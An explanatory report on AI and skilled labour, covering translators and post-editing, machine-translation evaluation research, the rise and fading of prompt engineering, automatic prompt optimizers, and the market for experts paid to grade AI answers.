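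Swedish records cover a much wider range of jobs. In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) compared workers whose occupations later shrank sharply with similar workers whose occupations did not. Between 1986 and 2013, the first group lost only 2–5% of their total earnings on average, partly because many changed occupation. But those who had started in the lowest-paid third of their occupation lost 8–11%. Sweden's strong unions and heavy spending on retraining may have helped, although Edin and colleagues found similarly modest, if less certain, average losses in the United States. Losses after mass layoffs are much larger, at 15% or more in the studies MIT IDE cites, so workers seem to fare much better when they can leave a declining skill in their own time.

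It also matters whether workers have good alternatives. Ek (2025), in *Worker specialization and the consequences of occupational decline*, estimated how much Swedish workers in routine jobs would lose by moving to their best alternative. Generalists, who had good alternatives, were much more likely to leave, and their wages then grew about as fast as those of similar workers who had started out in non-routine jobs. Specialists mostly stayed, and their wages grew more slowly. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, argue that whole economies behave similarly. When a new technology needs skills very different from those used elsewhere, experienced workers are slow to move, so the economy adjusts only as younger people enter the workforce.

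Flash programmers had good alternatives because Apple's letter left most other programming untouched, but generative AI affects many neighbouring skills at once. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, studied contracts on Upwork, another large freelance platform, before and after the release of ChatGPT. In the job categories most exposed to AI, a freelancer's listed skills and experience became less useful for predicting whom clients wanted, and the posted hourly rate became more useful. A freelancer who leaves one of these categories for a similar one may find that clients there also choose more on price.

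## Translators who correct machine translation

Translators were competing with cheap machine translation long before ChatGPT brought similar competition to other freelancers. Many now earn part of their income from post-editing, or correcting machine translations, which is one of the longest-running occupations built on checking AI output. *The status of post-editing in the language industry* cites a 2014 industry report in which 38.63% of respondents used machine translation. In the European Language Industry Survey, the share of translation businesses using it rose from more than 30% in 2023 to 40% in 2024 and more than 50% in 2025. The 2014 report isn't directly comparable with these surveys, so the lower figure for 2023 may not reflect a drop in use. By early 2026, almost every UK language company used AI in some way, according to ATC, an association of these companies.

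### How post-editors work and what they charge

A post-editor sees the original text next to the machine's version, usually in segments of a sentence or a paragraph. She can accept a segment, repair it or translate it again. Full post-editing should produce a text as good as a human translation, while light post-editing corrects only what would mislead or confuse a reader, not clumsy wording. Companies define these two levels differently.

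ISO 18587 (ISO, 2017), the international standard for correcting machine translation, sets requirements for full post-editing and for post-editors' competences and qualifications. It covers light post-editing only in an informative annex. A buyer who can't read the translation can therefore ask for a qualified post-editor and a defined process, but she won't know from either how many errors remain.

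Translators usually charge by the word, and often charge less for correcting machine translation (post-editing) than for translating from scratch. GTS Translation surveyed freelancers in 2025 and found that the most common discount among those who gave one was 10–30%. Some gave as much as 50%, and many resisted giving any. Only 12% said post-editing produces high-quality output, while another 66% called the output acceptable but in need of significant work.

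A translator who is paid less per word can still earn as much per hour if she works faster. Suppose she charges 10 cents a word and translates 400 words an hour, which earns her $40. To earn the same from post-editing, she has to get through 533 words an hour at a 25% discount and 800 at a 50% discount. That may be easy if the machine translation is good, but repairing a bad one can take longer than starting again. If she agrees to the discount before she has seen the text, she bears that risk. Translators told GTS that clients often underestimate the effort, and some now charge by the hour instead.

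According to Slator's *Five Ways AI Reshaped the Translation Industry in 2025*, 90–98% of industry survey respondents who used machine translation or large language models still did at least some post-editing. The figure excludes text that people paste into a free translation app and never send to a professional.

### Slower growth, then fewer translators

To study how free translation affects jobs, Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released Translate as an app. Translator employment did worse in places where people used Google Translate more. The app may not have been the cause, because people might have turned to it in places where translators were already leaving the trade. The study therefore also used an instrumental variable, something that affects how much people use the app but has no other connection with translators'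 jobs. That analysis supported the first result.

Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025) reports that a slight increase in the use of Google Translate was associated with a 0.71% drop in translators' job growth, and that the total came to about 28,000 fewer positions. That total is the difference between actual employment and an estimate of what it would otherwise have been, so it doesn't mean that 28,000 translators were dismissed. In VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025), a column on the same study, Llanos-Paredes and Frey report that better machine translation also reduced demand for foreign language skills in general.

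The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that growth in the number of interpreters and translators nearly stopped around 2010, and that their pay began to fall relative to the average at about the same time. More recently, the number of translators has fallen.

By contrast, Lightcast's *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023) found that translation apps had not reduced the number of job postings for language professionals, although more of the postings asked for AI skills. Both findings can be true, because postings might have grown without the apps, and they leave out much of the work that clients give to freelancers.

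### Who can see the errors

In 2018, researchers reported that a system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English, meaning that raters scored its translations no lower than a professional's. The raters were bilingual crowd workers who saw one sentence at a time. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) questioned both choices, on the grounds that experts notice more and that some errors show up only in a whole document.

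Freitag, Foster and colleagues tested this on a large scale in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021). They used 1,418 segments translated from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English, all from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual machine translation competition. Each text had ten versions, including two or three by human translators. For each language pair, six professional translators marked errors without knowing who or what had produced each version. They could see the whole document, and three of them marked each segment.

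Freitag and colleagues used a rubric in which each error adds points, so a lower score is better. A major error, such as a wrong meaning, adds 5 points and a minor one adds 1. Minor punctuation errors add only 0.1, because they don't change the meaning and software can easily fix them. A segment too garbled for anyone to pick out individual errors gets 25. They tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave stable rankings that still separated the systems.

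Suppose a German leaflet tells patients not to take their tablets on an empty stomach, even if they feel well. One system produces "Take the tablets on an empty stomach , even if you feel good." A translator gives this 5 error points for the missing "not", 1 for the slightly wrong "feel good" and 0.1 for the stray space before the comma, for a total of 6.1. If two other translators give the segment 5 and 6, its final score is the average, 5.7. Another system produces "The tablets you should not take on a stomach which is empty, even if you feel well," which scores 2 because it has two awkward phrases. The first version reads better, and someone who sees only the English can't tell that it is dangerous.

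The professionals' rankings were very different from WMT's. For Chinese to English, WMT's crowd workers, who compared each version with a reference translation, scored only one human translation and ranked it last of nine. The professionals ranked it second of ten, behind only another human translation. The two human versions averaged 3.43 and 3.62 penalty points per segment, compared with 5.03 for the best machine.

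These groups differed in method as well as skill, so Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and a separate group of professionals score the same translations on the same 0-to-6 scale. For English to German, the crowd's averages for the ten versions ranged only from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16. For Chinese to English, the crowd ranked a machine translation first and one of the human translations seventh, but the professionals ranked both human translations highest. Skill may not explain the whole difference, because each segment got three ratings from professionals but only one from the crowd.

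By 2020, software was also better than the cheap crowd raters at judging translations, though not better than the professionals. Almost all the automatic metrics in the competition, which are programs that score translations, agreed with the professionals' error marks more closely than WMT's own human ratings did.

### Software trained on experts' marks

Expert marking is expensive. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking took about 950 ratings per system for English to German and about 3,700 for Chinese to English. They published their marks, and developers used marks like these to train better metrics. Such a metric takes in the original, the translation and sometimes a human reference translation. The developer adjusts it until its scores or highlighted errors resemble the experts'. Other developers ask a general-purpose language model for a score, a practice now common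 far beyond translation.

How well these tools agree with people depends on the task. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared dozens of them with human annotators across 16 language pairs. In judging which of two translation systems was better overall, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.849 out of 1. A control program that used only the original text, and so couldn't distinguish the systems, scored 0.509.

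Judging single segments was much harder. Given two translations of the same segment, the best tool agreed with the human annotator about 56% of the time on which was better or whether they were equal, compared with 49% for GPT-4.1. Annotators rated about a fifth of the pairs equal, so a coin flip between the two translations would score about 40%. The best tool needed a human reference translation, which a buyer of translations normally doesn't have.

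Post-editors need to know where the errors are, and the gap between tools and people looks widest on this task. Lavie and colleagues compared the text each tool marked as wrong with the text an annotator had marked, using F1, a score that combines precision and recall. The best tool averaged 13.5%, compared with 47.5% for a second human annotator. The human score varied greatly by language pair. It was 93% for English to Maasai, where whole segments were often wrong, but only about 12% for English to Japanese and English to Chinese, where the best tools reached 10% and 9%. In those two pairs, low scores may reflect disagreement between people as much as any weakness in the software.

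Some of the tools' failures were basic. Several translation systems produced the wrong language, dialect or script, such as Serbian in Latin letters when the task required Cyrillic. A second annotator identified disastrous English-to-Serbian translations with an F1 of 86%, while the best tool scored 74%. For Egyptian Arabic, the scores were 98% and 84%. But for Icelandic and Russian, the best tools did slightly better than the second annotator.

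In 2026, even small models became good at comparing translation systems. *CompactQE* (2026) reports that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters agreed with human judgments of whole systems more closely than human annotators agreed with one another. The same models also mark errors and correct the translation, which is the post-editor's whole job. *Hy-MT3* (2026) cites the findings on WMT's 2026 evaluation task, which are subtitled *Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators*.

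### Where experts are still needed

WMT still relies on people for its final rankings. In 2025 its organizers published an early ranking based on automatic metrics, but said that human evaluation was more reliable and would replace it (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*). The subtitle of the 2026 findings, *Contrastive dynamic human evaluation at scale*, suggests that round used human evaluation too.

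People still have to judge translations partly because developers train translation systems to score well on automatic metrics, which makes those metrics less trustworthy. When Lavie and colleagues left out the systems most likely to have been trained this way, agreement between COMET-22, a widely used metric, and human rankings of systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770. Checking the metrics therefore requires a continuing supply of judgments that no system has been trained to match.

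Unfamiliar subjects are also a problem for translation metrics. *Who Watches the Watchmen?* (2026) tested metrics on chemical texts, which were outside their usual field, and found that their agreement with people was 0.78–0.83, compared with 0.96 between people.

Someone also has to test the software that checks translations. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, describe a very cheap tool, built by translation companies, that separates faultless segments from faulty ones. It gets a score from an ordinary OpenAI model and applies a cut-off, which the developers chose using experts' past marks. Garland and Berger had no such marks for Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks, so they took 2,000 segments, assumed they were all correct and added random errors to half of them. They admit this is far from a real test, since a machine's own mistakes are rarely random.

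Even experts need enough time to find translation errors. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, had 13 professional linguists use a new marking scheme to re-mark English texts translated into Russian for WMT's 2024 round. The linguists took a median of 6.31 minutes per segment for each translation and found 4.66 errors per segment, whereas WMT's annotators had taken 34 seconds and found 0.65. A second group, who had good English but weren't required to have a translation degree or experience, used WMT's own method, took about two and a half minutes and found 3.34. Much of the improvement therefore came from more careful annotators rather than from the new scheme or professional training, though the study can't fully separate the effects of skill and time.

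The extra care changed the ranking. WMT's annotators had ranked the human translation first by error count, but the linguists ranked it third, behind two AI systems. Popov and colleagues conclude that the best systems may now be more accurate than human translators but still less fluent. In 2021, human translators led mostly because they were more accurate, though that comparison covered other languages.

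These segments averaged about 35 words or word-parts, so the linguists covered roughly 330 words or word-parts an hour, which is slower than the translator in the pricing example translates from scratch. The linguists had to classify and grade every error, which a post-editor doesn't, but a post-editor working at a 25% discount clearly can't work nearly this carefully.

### Did buyers need the checking?

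Clients expect to pay less for expert checking even though it is still difficult. One explanation is that they can't judge how carefully it was done. If nobody at a company reads Russian, the company can't tell whether the post-editor of its Russian manual spent six minutes on a segment or 34 seconds. If it then chooses a cheaper post-editor, the careful one has to work faster or find other clients.

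Translators' associations have tried to make the difference between translation and post-editing visible. In April 2025, after it emerged that post-editors of books were receiving library lending payments as translators, the Danish Translators' Association and the Danish Authors' Society declared that publishers should not label post-editing as translation (Slator, *Should Linguists Be Credited for Book Post-Editing*). The associations have their members' status and income to protect, but readers can learn from a label whether a book was post-edited, which they couldn't easily find out from the text.

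The other explanation is that most buyers never needed an expert. Google Translate slowed the growth of translators' jobs in the 2010s, when even people who knew only one of the languages could often spot its mistakes. People used it anyway, just as doctors accepted a worse search that they could run themselves. A clumsy sentence does little harm to a tourist reading a menu. As systems become more accurate, an expert also finds fewer serious errors, so her check is worth less even to a buyer who understands its value.

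Language companies say that some buyers notice bad translations. Slator reports that customers often returned to human translators in 2025 after AI-only translation failed, and that a lack of confidence held back adoption more than a lack of capability did. The industry sells human review, so it has an interest in saying this, but the claim is plausible for failures bad enough to cause complaints.

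The evidence on jobs favours the second explanation for most text, because a free app with no checking slowed hiring. The first explanation fits better where an error is serious and hard to spot, as in the tablet leaflet. Nobody has tested the two directly by giving buyers a trustworthy quality score for each translation and seeing whether they pay more for the better ones.

Cheap tools like Garland and Berger's could supply such scores, at least in languages with enough expert marks. They would also let an agency send the post-editor only the faulty segments. She would handle fewer words, but a larger share of them would be difficult, so today's discounted rates would be too low. If agencies raised rates to match, there would be fewer post-editing jobs but each would pay better, as happened with accounting clerks after 1980.

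## Prompt engineering, 2022 to 2026

Early in 2023, the AI company Anthropic advertised for a "prompt engineer and librarian" at a salary of up to $335,000. The new hire would build a searchable collection of prompts that worked and help customers who didn't know how to write their own, much as medical librarians once worded database queries for doctors. Specialists ran database searches for other people for about two decades before most users took over the task themselves. Employers began to treat prompt engineering as part of other jobs almost as soon as it became an occupation.

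### The title and the skill

Job seekers' interest in prompt engineering peaked about five months after ChatGPT's release. In January 2023, 2 in every million searches on the job site Indeed were for prompt engineer roles. The figure rose to 144 per million by April and later settled at 20 to 30. These searches may reflect news stories about six-figure pay as much as real openings.

Employers planned few prompt engineer roles. In a survey published in 2025, Microsoft asked 31,000 workers in 31 countries which new roles their companies were considering for the next 12 to 18 months, and prompt engineer came second from last. According to OODA Loop's *The AI Skills Employers Actually Want In 2026*, employers often want prompt engineering as a skill but rarely make it a separate job. They prefer marketers, engineers and analysts who can use AI in their existing jobs.

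Most counts of job ads show demand for AI skills still rising. The Decoder's *UK's job market is splitting in two as AI demand surges* reports that 9.4% of Indeed's UK postings mentioned AI by late June 2026, up from about 2% in 2023. LinkedIn found that postings requiring AI literacy grew by more than 70% in a year, according to CIO Dive. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) reports 11-fold growth in US demand for "AI fluency" since 2022. Mentions of prompt engineering itself have risen too, up 150% on the Australian job site SEEK in September 2026, according to Dynamic Business' *Show your work(flow)*.

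The next month, Workday (2026), which sells software to personnel departments and publishes a regular report on the global workforce, reported a contrary finding. Demand for basic AI skills in job ads had fallen by 25% within months, while demand for people who really know how to work with AI had jumped. The Israeli news site Walla reported these results under the headline *כולם למדו לכתוב פרומפטים. עכשיו המעסיקים כבר רוצים משהו אחר* (2026), which means "Everyone learned to write prompts. Now employers want something else."

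These figures could all be right. A count that starts near zero can grow elevenfold and still cover a small share of ads, and "AI fluency" may include far more than prompting. Employers also rarely list skills they expect every applicant to have, such as literacy. Workday's figure is what one would expect if basic prompting were becoming one of those skills, but a few months of ads are weak evidence. None of these counts measures what employers pay for prompting on its own.

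The supply side gives better grounds for expecting a small premium. HRD's *Despite worker upskilling, few employers hiring for AI skills* describes a report by Indeed and Udemy, a seller of online courses. Manufacturing employees devoted about 60% of their learning to AI, although employers in the sector were still hiring for traditional needs such as quality control. People who take online courses aren't typical factory workers, but these ones readily took up AI before employers asked them to. Flash took months or years to learn. If people can pick up prompting in their spare time, supply is highly elastic almost from the start, and a jump in demand has little time to raise pay.

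### Why particular techniques lost value

The best-known prompting technique was to tell the model to "think step by step". A language model generates each piece of text based on the text before it, so if it writes out the intermediate steps of a problem, its final answer can build on them. Researchers described this in 2022 as chain-of-thought prompting, and for a while people who knew about it got noticeably better answers than people who didn't.

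In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the Wharton business school measured how much of that advantage remained. They gave eight models 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Because a model can answer the same question differently each time, they asked every question 25 times with each of three prompts. In one they told the model to answer directly without explanation, in another they told it to think step by step, and in the third they gave neither instruction.

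Five of the models were of an older type, without special training to reason before answering. Compared with the direct-answer prompt, "think step by step" raised average accuracy by 13.5% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5. The smallest gain, 4.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, could have been due to chance. An ordinary user would gain less from the technique, since many of the models wrote out some reasoning anyway unless the prompt forbade it.

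The other three were reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The instruction raised accuracy by 2.9% for OpenAI's o3-mini and 3.1% for its o4-mini, and lowered it by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also made answers take 20–80% longer. The developers had built the technique into the product, so users now got most of the benefit without needing to know about it.

Even where the instruction helped on average, it could make a model less reliable. Meincke and colleagues also counted the questions that a model got right all 25 times. By that measure, Sonnet 3.5 improved by 10.1%, but Gemini 1.5 Pro declined by 17.2%. Suppose the instruction raises the number of correct answers to a hard question from 5 to 15, but lowers it for an easy one from 25 to 24. The average goes up, but the model gets one fewer question right all 25 times. Someone building a billing system on the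 model might prefer the prompt without the instruction.

Another common technique was to give the model an expert persona, as in "you are a physics expert". In December 2025 some of the same researchers published a test of this on six models, using graduate-level questions in science, engineering and law. Matching the persona to the question's subject did not significantly change accuracy, except in Gemini 2.0 Flash, which improved. Personas such as a layperson or a toddler generally made answers worse.

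A persona can matter when a request has many acceptable answers, though it can't supply physics that the model never learned. Willison (2026) gives an example from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5.2, a model released in November 2026. The documentation suggests a sentence that makes the model the "owner and long-term maintainer" of the code it is working on. In tests on small programming tasks, the model merged duplicated code into one shared function in under 10% of runs without the sentence and in about 75% of runs with it. Duplicated code often works until somebody has to change it, so the sentence affects a design choice that the request left open.

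The large effect of this one sentence shows that wording still matters with a very capable model. But Anthropic published the sentence for anyone to copy. A prompt engineer who had found it first would have had an advantage only until it was published.

Some advice even became harmful. In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), the software developer Simon Willison interviews Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar, who work on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Shihipar says that removing examples from prompts was extremely helpful with the newest models, which came up with more creative solutions than the examples offered. Willison says this contradicts one of his main prompting tips, which is to give the model examples. Long lists of prohibitions had also begun to reduce quality, partly because they could contradict what the user asked for.

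The team now writes a separate system prompt for each model. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a product sends to the model along with the user's message. Only the newest models get the short version, because older ones still need the examples and rules. Someone who learned to prompt in 2024 and kept the same habits could therefore get worse results from a 2026 model than a beginner who typed a plain request.

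### From prompts to context

In a July 2026 interview, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code and leads its development, said that "prompt engineer" was once a popular job opening, that "context engineer" then took its place, and that he expects such waves to come and go (Search Engine Journal, *Head Of Anthropic’s Claude Code Says Prompt Engineering Not That Important*). He thinks the skill now lies in choosing a task that seems slightly too hard for the model and giving the model a way to verify its work. He says verification is probably the most important thing that people get wrong.

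Context engineering means assembling everything the model receives. Most of this is material other than the user's message, including the system prompt, saved memories, files that describe a project, and "skills", short guides that the model opens when it needs them. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (Shihipar, 2026) explains that this is harder than writing a single prompt because the same instructions apply to thousands of different requests, so an instruction that suits most of them will be wrong for some.

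Claude Code's old system prompt told the model not to comment its code by default, and never to write a comment longer than one short line. Comments are notes for human readers, and older models often wrote incorrect ones. But complicated code sometimes needs a long comment, and some users want more comments. The new prompt tells the model to match the style of the surrounding code. With many changes like this, the Claude Code team removed over 80% of the system prompt for its most advanced models and found no measurable loss on its coding tests.

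Shihipar advises users to leave out anything the model can find on its own and to write down what is peculiar to their own projects. A tax firm doesn't need to explain depreciation to such a model, but it should mention that one partner insists on seeing every return with foreign income, because the model can't learn that from the tax code. An office manager may know more such facts than any prompt engineer.

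Software has also begun to take over context engineering, the successor to prompt engineering. Claude Code now automatically saves facts to its memory, which users once did by hand. Its `/doctor` command trims a user's instruction files to suit the new models. Anthropic was automating part of context engineering while still explaining the skill to customers.

The rest goes out of date quickly. In Huxiu's *Claude Code创始人Boris Cherny：Opus 5可连续运行数周，编程正在被解决* (2026), a Chinese transcript of his interview, Cherny advises users to delete their customized instructions every six months and restore only those that the model repeatedly fails without. He adds that even a set of test problems for judging a model lasts only one to three model generations, because models soon solve nearly all of it. When knowledge of a tool lasts months instead of years, veterans have little chance to build a lead over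 newcomers.

Cherny gives an example of a prompt that needed no special wording. He asked Claude to rewrite Anthropic's desktop app in Swift, Apple's programming language. He told it to run the existing app on a virtual Mac, compare screenshots pixel by pixel with the new version, and continue until it had finished. These instructions contain a complete test of success, but Cherny had to see that the old app could be used to check the new one. Finding such a test is fairly easy for a rewrite and much harder for a tax memo or a business plan.

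Since Anthropic sells Claude Code, Cherny has a commercial reason to say that anyone can use it well. The shortened system prompt is stronger evidence than his advice, because deleting instructions that still mattered would have damaged Anthropic's own product. But the company chose the tests, and the finding covers programming, where a model can often run its code to check whether it is correct.

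A few people still write prompts with great care. In Willison's interview, Shihipar says that Claude Code's system prompt is one of the parts of the product with a designated owner, who must approve every change. Wu says the team runs a large set of tests on each change but is never completely confident that it improves the output. A good system prompt improves the results of everyone who uses the product, so a company can afford to pay the person who writes it very well. But it needs only a few such people, and each improvement they make reduces the prompting users have to do.

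### Software that rewrites prompts

Software can also find a good prompt by trial and error. An automatic prompt optimizer starts with an ordinary prompt, a set of example tasks and a way to score the results. GEPA, which Lakshya Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025, is one of the better-known methods. In outline, it works like this:

1. Run the current prompt on a few of the examples and score the outputs.
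2. Show a language model the outputs, the scores and any written feedback, and ask it to work out what went wrong and propose a better prompt.
3. Run the new prompt on the same few examples, and discard it unless it scores higher.
4. If it does score higher, test it on a larger set of examples and add it to a pool of candidates.
5. Pick a prompt from the pool and start again, until the budget runs out.

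Suppose a shop wants a model to sort customers' emails into refund requests, complaints and questions. An employee labels 100 old emails, and a one-line prompt sorts 70 of them correctly. In a batch of five, the model mistakes two polite refund requests for questions. The optimizer passes these failures to a language model, which proposes a new rule that any email asking for money back is a refund request, however polite it is. The revised prompt sorts all five correctly, and then 80 of the full 100.

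An optimizer that kept only the best prompt so far could get stuck. Suppose another revision sorts only 76 emails correctly, but these include four about damaged parcels that every other prompt gets wrong. GEPA keeps this revision as well as the best prompt, because it retains any candidate that does best on at least one example. A later revision can then start from the one that handles damaged parcels. In tests by its developers, GEPA beat a standard reinforcement-learning method, which adjusts the model instead of the prompt, by up to 20%. It also needed up to 35 times fewer trial runs.

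Prompt optimization works only if somebody first decides what counts as a good result. If the employee had labelled every angry refund request as a complaint, the optimizer would have searched for a prompt that reproduced her mistake. She also has to decide how much each error matters. If losing a refund request drives away a customer while misfiling a question wastes two minutes, a score that counts both errors equally will lead to the wrong prompt.

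Almost anyone at the shop could label the emails. To score tax memos, the firm needs someone who can tell a correct memo from one that only sounds correct, and she might spend days marking a hundred of them. An optimizer removes much of the need for skill in wording a request, but makes skill in checking the answer more valuable. The same happened in translation, where developers needed experts to mark errors so they could train the software that judges translations.

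### How much users add by adapting

Automatic rewriting can do harm when it has no such score to work towards. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a December 2023 experiment that tested this and the larger question of how much users contribute when a model improves. In it, 1,893 people tried to copy a picture by describing it to an image generator. They had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts. Everyone earned $4, and the best fifth got another $8.

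Jahani and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one of three systems: DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released in 2022; its 2023 successor, DALL-E 3; or a version of DALL-E 3 in which the language model GPT-4 rewrote the prompt, without the user's knowledge, before the image generator received it. Software then scored how closely each image resembled the target.

People using DALL-E 3 made closer copies than people using DALL-E 2, but the difference was only 0.0164 on the similarity scale, about a fifth of a standard deviation, so the two groups' results overlapped heavily. The DALL-E 3 users also wrote 24% longer prompts. The extra length seems to have added description, since nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the words in both groups.

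Jahani and colleagues reran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts, unchanged, on DALL-E 3 to find out how much of the gain came from the longer prompts. The images improved by 0.0084, or 51% of the total gain. The rest came from the better prompts people wrote when they could see what DALL-E 3 could do. Those prompts brought no clear benefit on DALL-E 2, which apparently couldn't use the added detail.

When GPT-4 rewrote the prompts, users beat the DALL-E 2 group by only 0.0069. The rewriting had erased 58% of the gain, with a margin of error from 40% to 76%. GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning. It received the user's words but not the target picture, so it got no feedback when its additions made the copy worse. An optimizer like GEPA would have had the similarity score as feedback and might have matched or beaten the human users, but the experiment didn't test that.

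The 49% share suggests that prompting is a valuable skill, but it wasn't scarce. None of the participants were expert prompt engineers, and they improved within a single session by trial and error. Strong and weak performers also showed no clear difference in how much they gained from adapting their prompts, though the upgrade as a whole helped weak performers more.

Jahani and colleagues use a simple model to explain why a better system should narrow the gap between users. Quality depends on the AI model's capacity θ, the user's skill s and the effort x that she puts into her prompts:

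quality = 1 − e^(−θsx)

Each unit of effort costs her k. An extra unit adds θs × e^(−θsx) to quality, so she does best to stop when this has fallen to k. At that point e^(−θsx) equals k/(θs), which gives:

best quality = 1 − k/(θs)

Take a cost of 0.05 and two users with skills of 0.4 and 0.8. Doubling the model's capacity from 0.5 to 1 then has this effect:

| Model capacity | Best quality, skill 0.4 | Best quality, skill 0.8 | Gap |
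|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.9375 | 0.0625 |

The less skilled user now does as well as the more skilled one did before the upgrade, and the gap between them has halved. If capacity could keep doubling, the gap would halve each time.

The formula fits the experiment less well on effort. Jahani and colleagues write that a more capable model leads users to put more work into their prompts, but by their equation this is true only while best quality is below about 0.63. In the example above, the less skilled user's best effort drops from 6.9 units to 5.2 because the new model gets her close to the maximum sooner. The participants in the experiment instead wrote longer prompts.

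The assumption that quality has a maximum is stronger. Quality can't exceed 1, so as the model improves, all users approach the same ceiling and the gap between them has to close. This fits a task like copying a picture, where a perfect result exists and anyone can recognise it, but not Terence Tao's conversation about the Jacobian conjecture, where a better model let an expert attempt something a novice could not have asked for. If experts respond to each new model by taking on harder problems, the gap in what people achieve could grow while the gap on any fixed task shrinks.

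The participants also had the target beside them on the screen, which made trial and error easy. Most people who ask a model for advice can't see how far its answer is from the right one. In a trial of medical chatbots covered later, lay people using the chatbots did much worse than the chatbots did alone. Both image generators are also old. The evidence on newer models, such as Claude Code's shorter system prompt, is about instructions that a product's developers wrote, and it doesn't repeat the test with ordinary users.

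### Do users improve with practice?

If prompting still takes time to learn, people who have used a model for longer should get more out of it. The March 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index examined a week of conversations with Claude from that February (Anthropic, 2026). Conversations by users who had signed up at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed than those by other users.

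The experienced users might simply have brought easier tasks. When Anthropic compared users only within narrow categories, such as financial analysis of specific companies, the difference fell to about 3 points. It rose to about 4 after Anthropic also adjusted for country, type of use and choice of model. The experienced users were also more likely to go back and forth with Claude, and less likely to hand over the whole task with one instruction.

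Anthropic suggests that these users may have learned by doing, but acknowledges that they may have been different from the start. Early adopters often had technical jobs. The schooling needed to understand a user's prompts rose by almost a year for each additional year since signing up, and chatting with Claude is unlikely to have educated people that fast. Comparing users within categories doesn't solve this problem, because a student and a banker with twenty years' experience who both ask for help valuing a company are doing the same task. The banker's advantage would then be domain knowledge, which she would bring to any model.

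People who got poor results may also have stopped using Claude, which would raise the average success rate among long-standing users. Suppose 100 people sign up, and 50 of them succeed in 80% of their conversations and 50 in 60%, for an average of 70%. Within six months, 25 of the less successful users give up. The average for those who stay is about 73%, although nobody has learned anything. Such selection could produce a difference as large as the one Anthropic found.

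Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded, using only the transcript, so it couldn't check later results such as whether a client's tax return was correct. An experienced user who states her aims clearly makes it easier for Claude to recognize that they were met, which may raise her score even if her results are no better. To separate the effect of practice from these other explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people over time or train a random half of them, and have experts mark the results.

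Even if practice explains the whole difference, it offers little support for a lasting pay premium, because six months of ordinary use would be enough to gain a few percentage points. A company could get the same advantage by giving its existing staff AI accounts and waiting, which limits how much it would pay a prompting specialist in the meantime.

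## Experts paid to grade AI answers

The translators who mark errors for software developers are part of a much larger industry that sells expert judgment. Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI hire professionals to write tasks for AI models and grade the answers, then sell the results to the companies that train the models. The work is mostly checking, but clients can keep using an expert's judgments long after the expert has moved to another job.

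Josh Dzieza described the market for experts who grade AI answers in *You Could Be Next*, a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine based on interviews with more than 30 workers. According to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", thousands of people wrote sample replies for early chatbots and rated the models' attempts. Models trained on these ratings sounded clever but were often unreliable. Programming was an exception because a computer can test code by running it, which lets a model learn by trial and error. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who can write down what counts as good work.

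Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 to match overseas engineers with technology companies. AI developers kept asking it for experts, so it began supplying them, and by 2025 investors valued it at $10 billion. About 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 graduates registered. The jobs include chef, police sergeant, private detective and expert in the humour of North American teenagers.

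### What the advertisements offer

In October 2026, recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physics specialists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which summarizes a Bloomberg report. Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, an interview with one of Mercor's founders, gives a rate of $150 an hour for poets.

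Generalists, who need no particular profession, have done less well. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that Elon Musk's company xAI had dismissed about 500 of them and planned to employ ten times as many specialists. Specialist work doesn't always pay well either. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* collects hourly rates from the platforms' public job boards. It gives these medians for the four weeks to 4 December 2026:

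| Type of role | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |
| Any role in English | $160 (Alignerr) | $12 (OpenTrain AI) |

Part of the spread in pay comes from platforms hiring in different countries. But even among jobs open to US residents, the median rate for law, medicine and finance was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Few American lawyers would work for $24 an hour, so the low-paying listings probably either require much less expertise or go unfilled.

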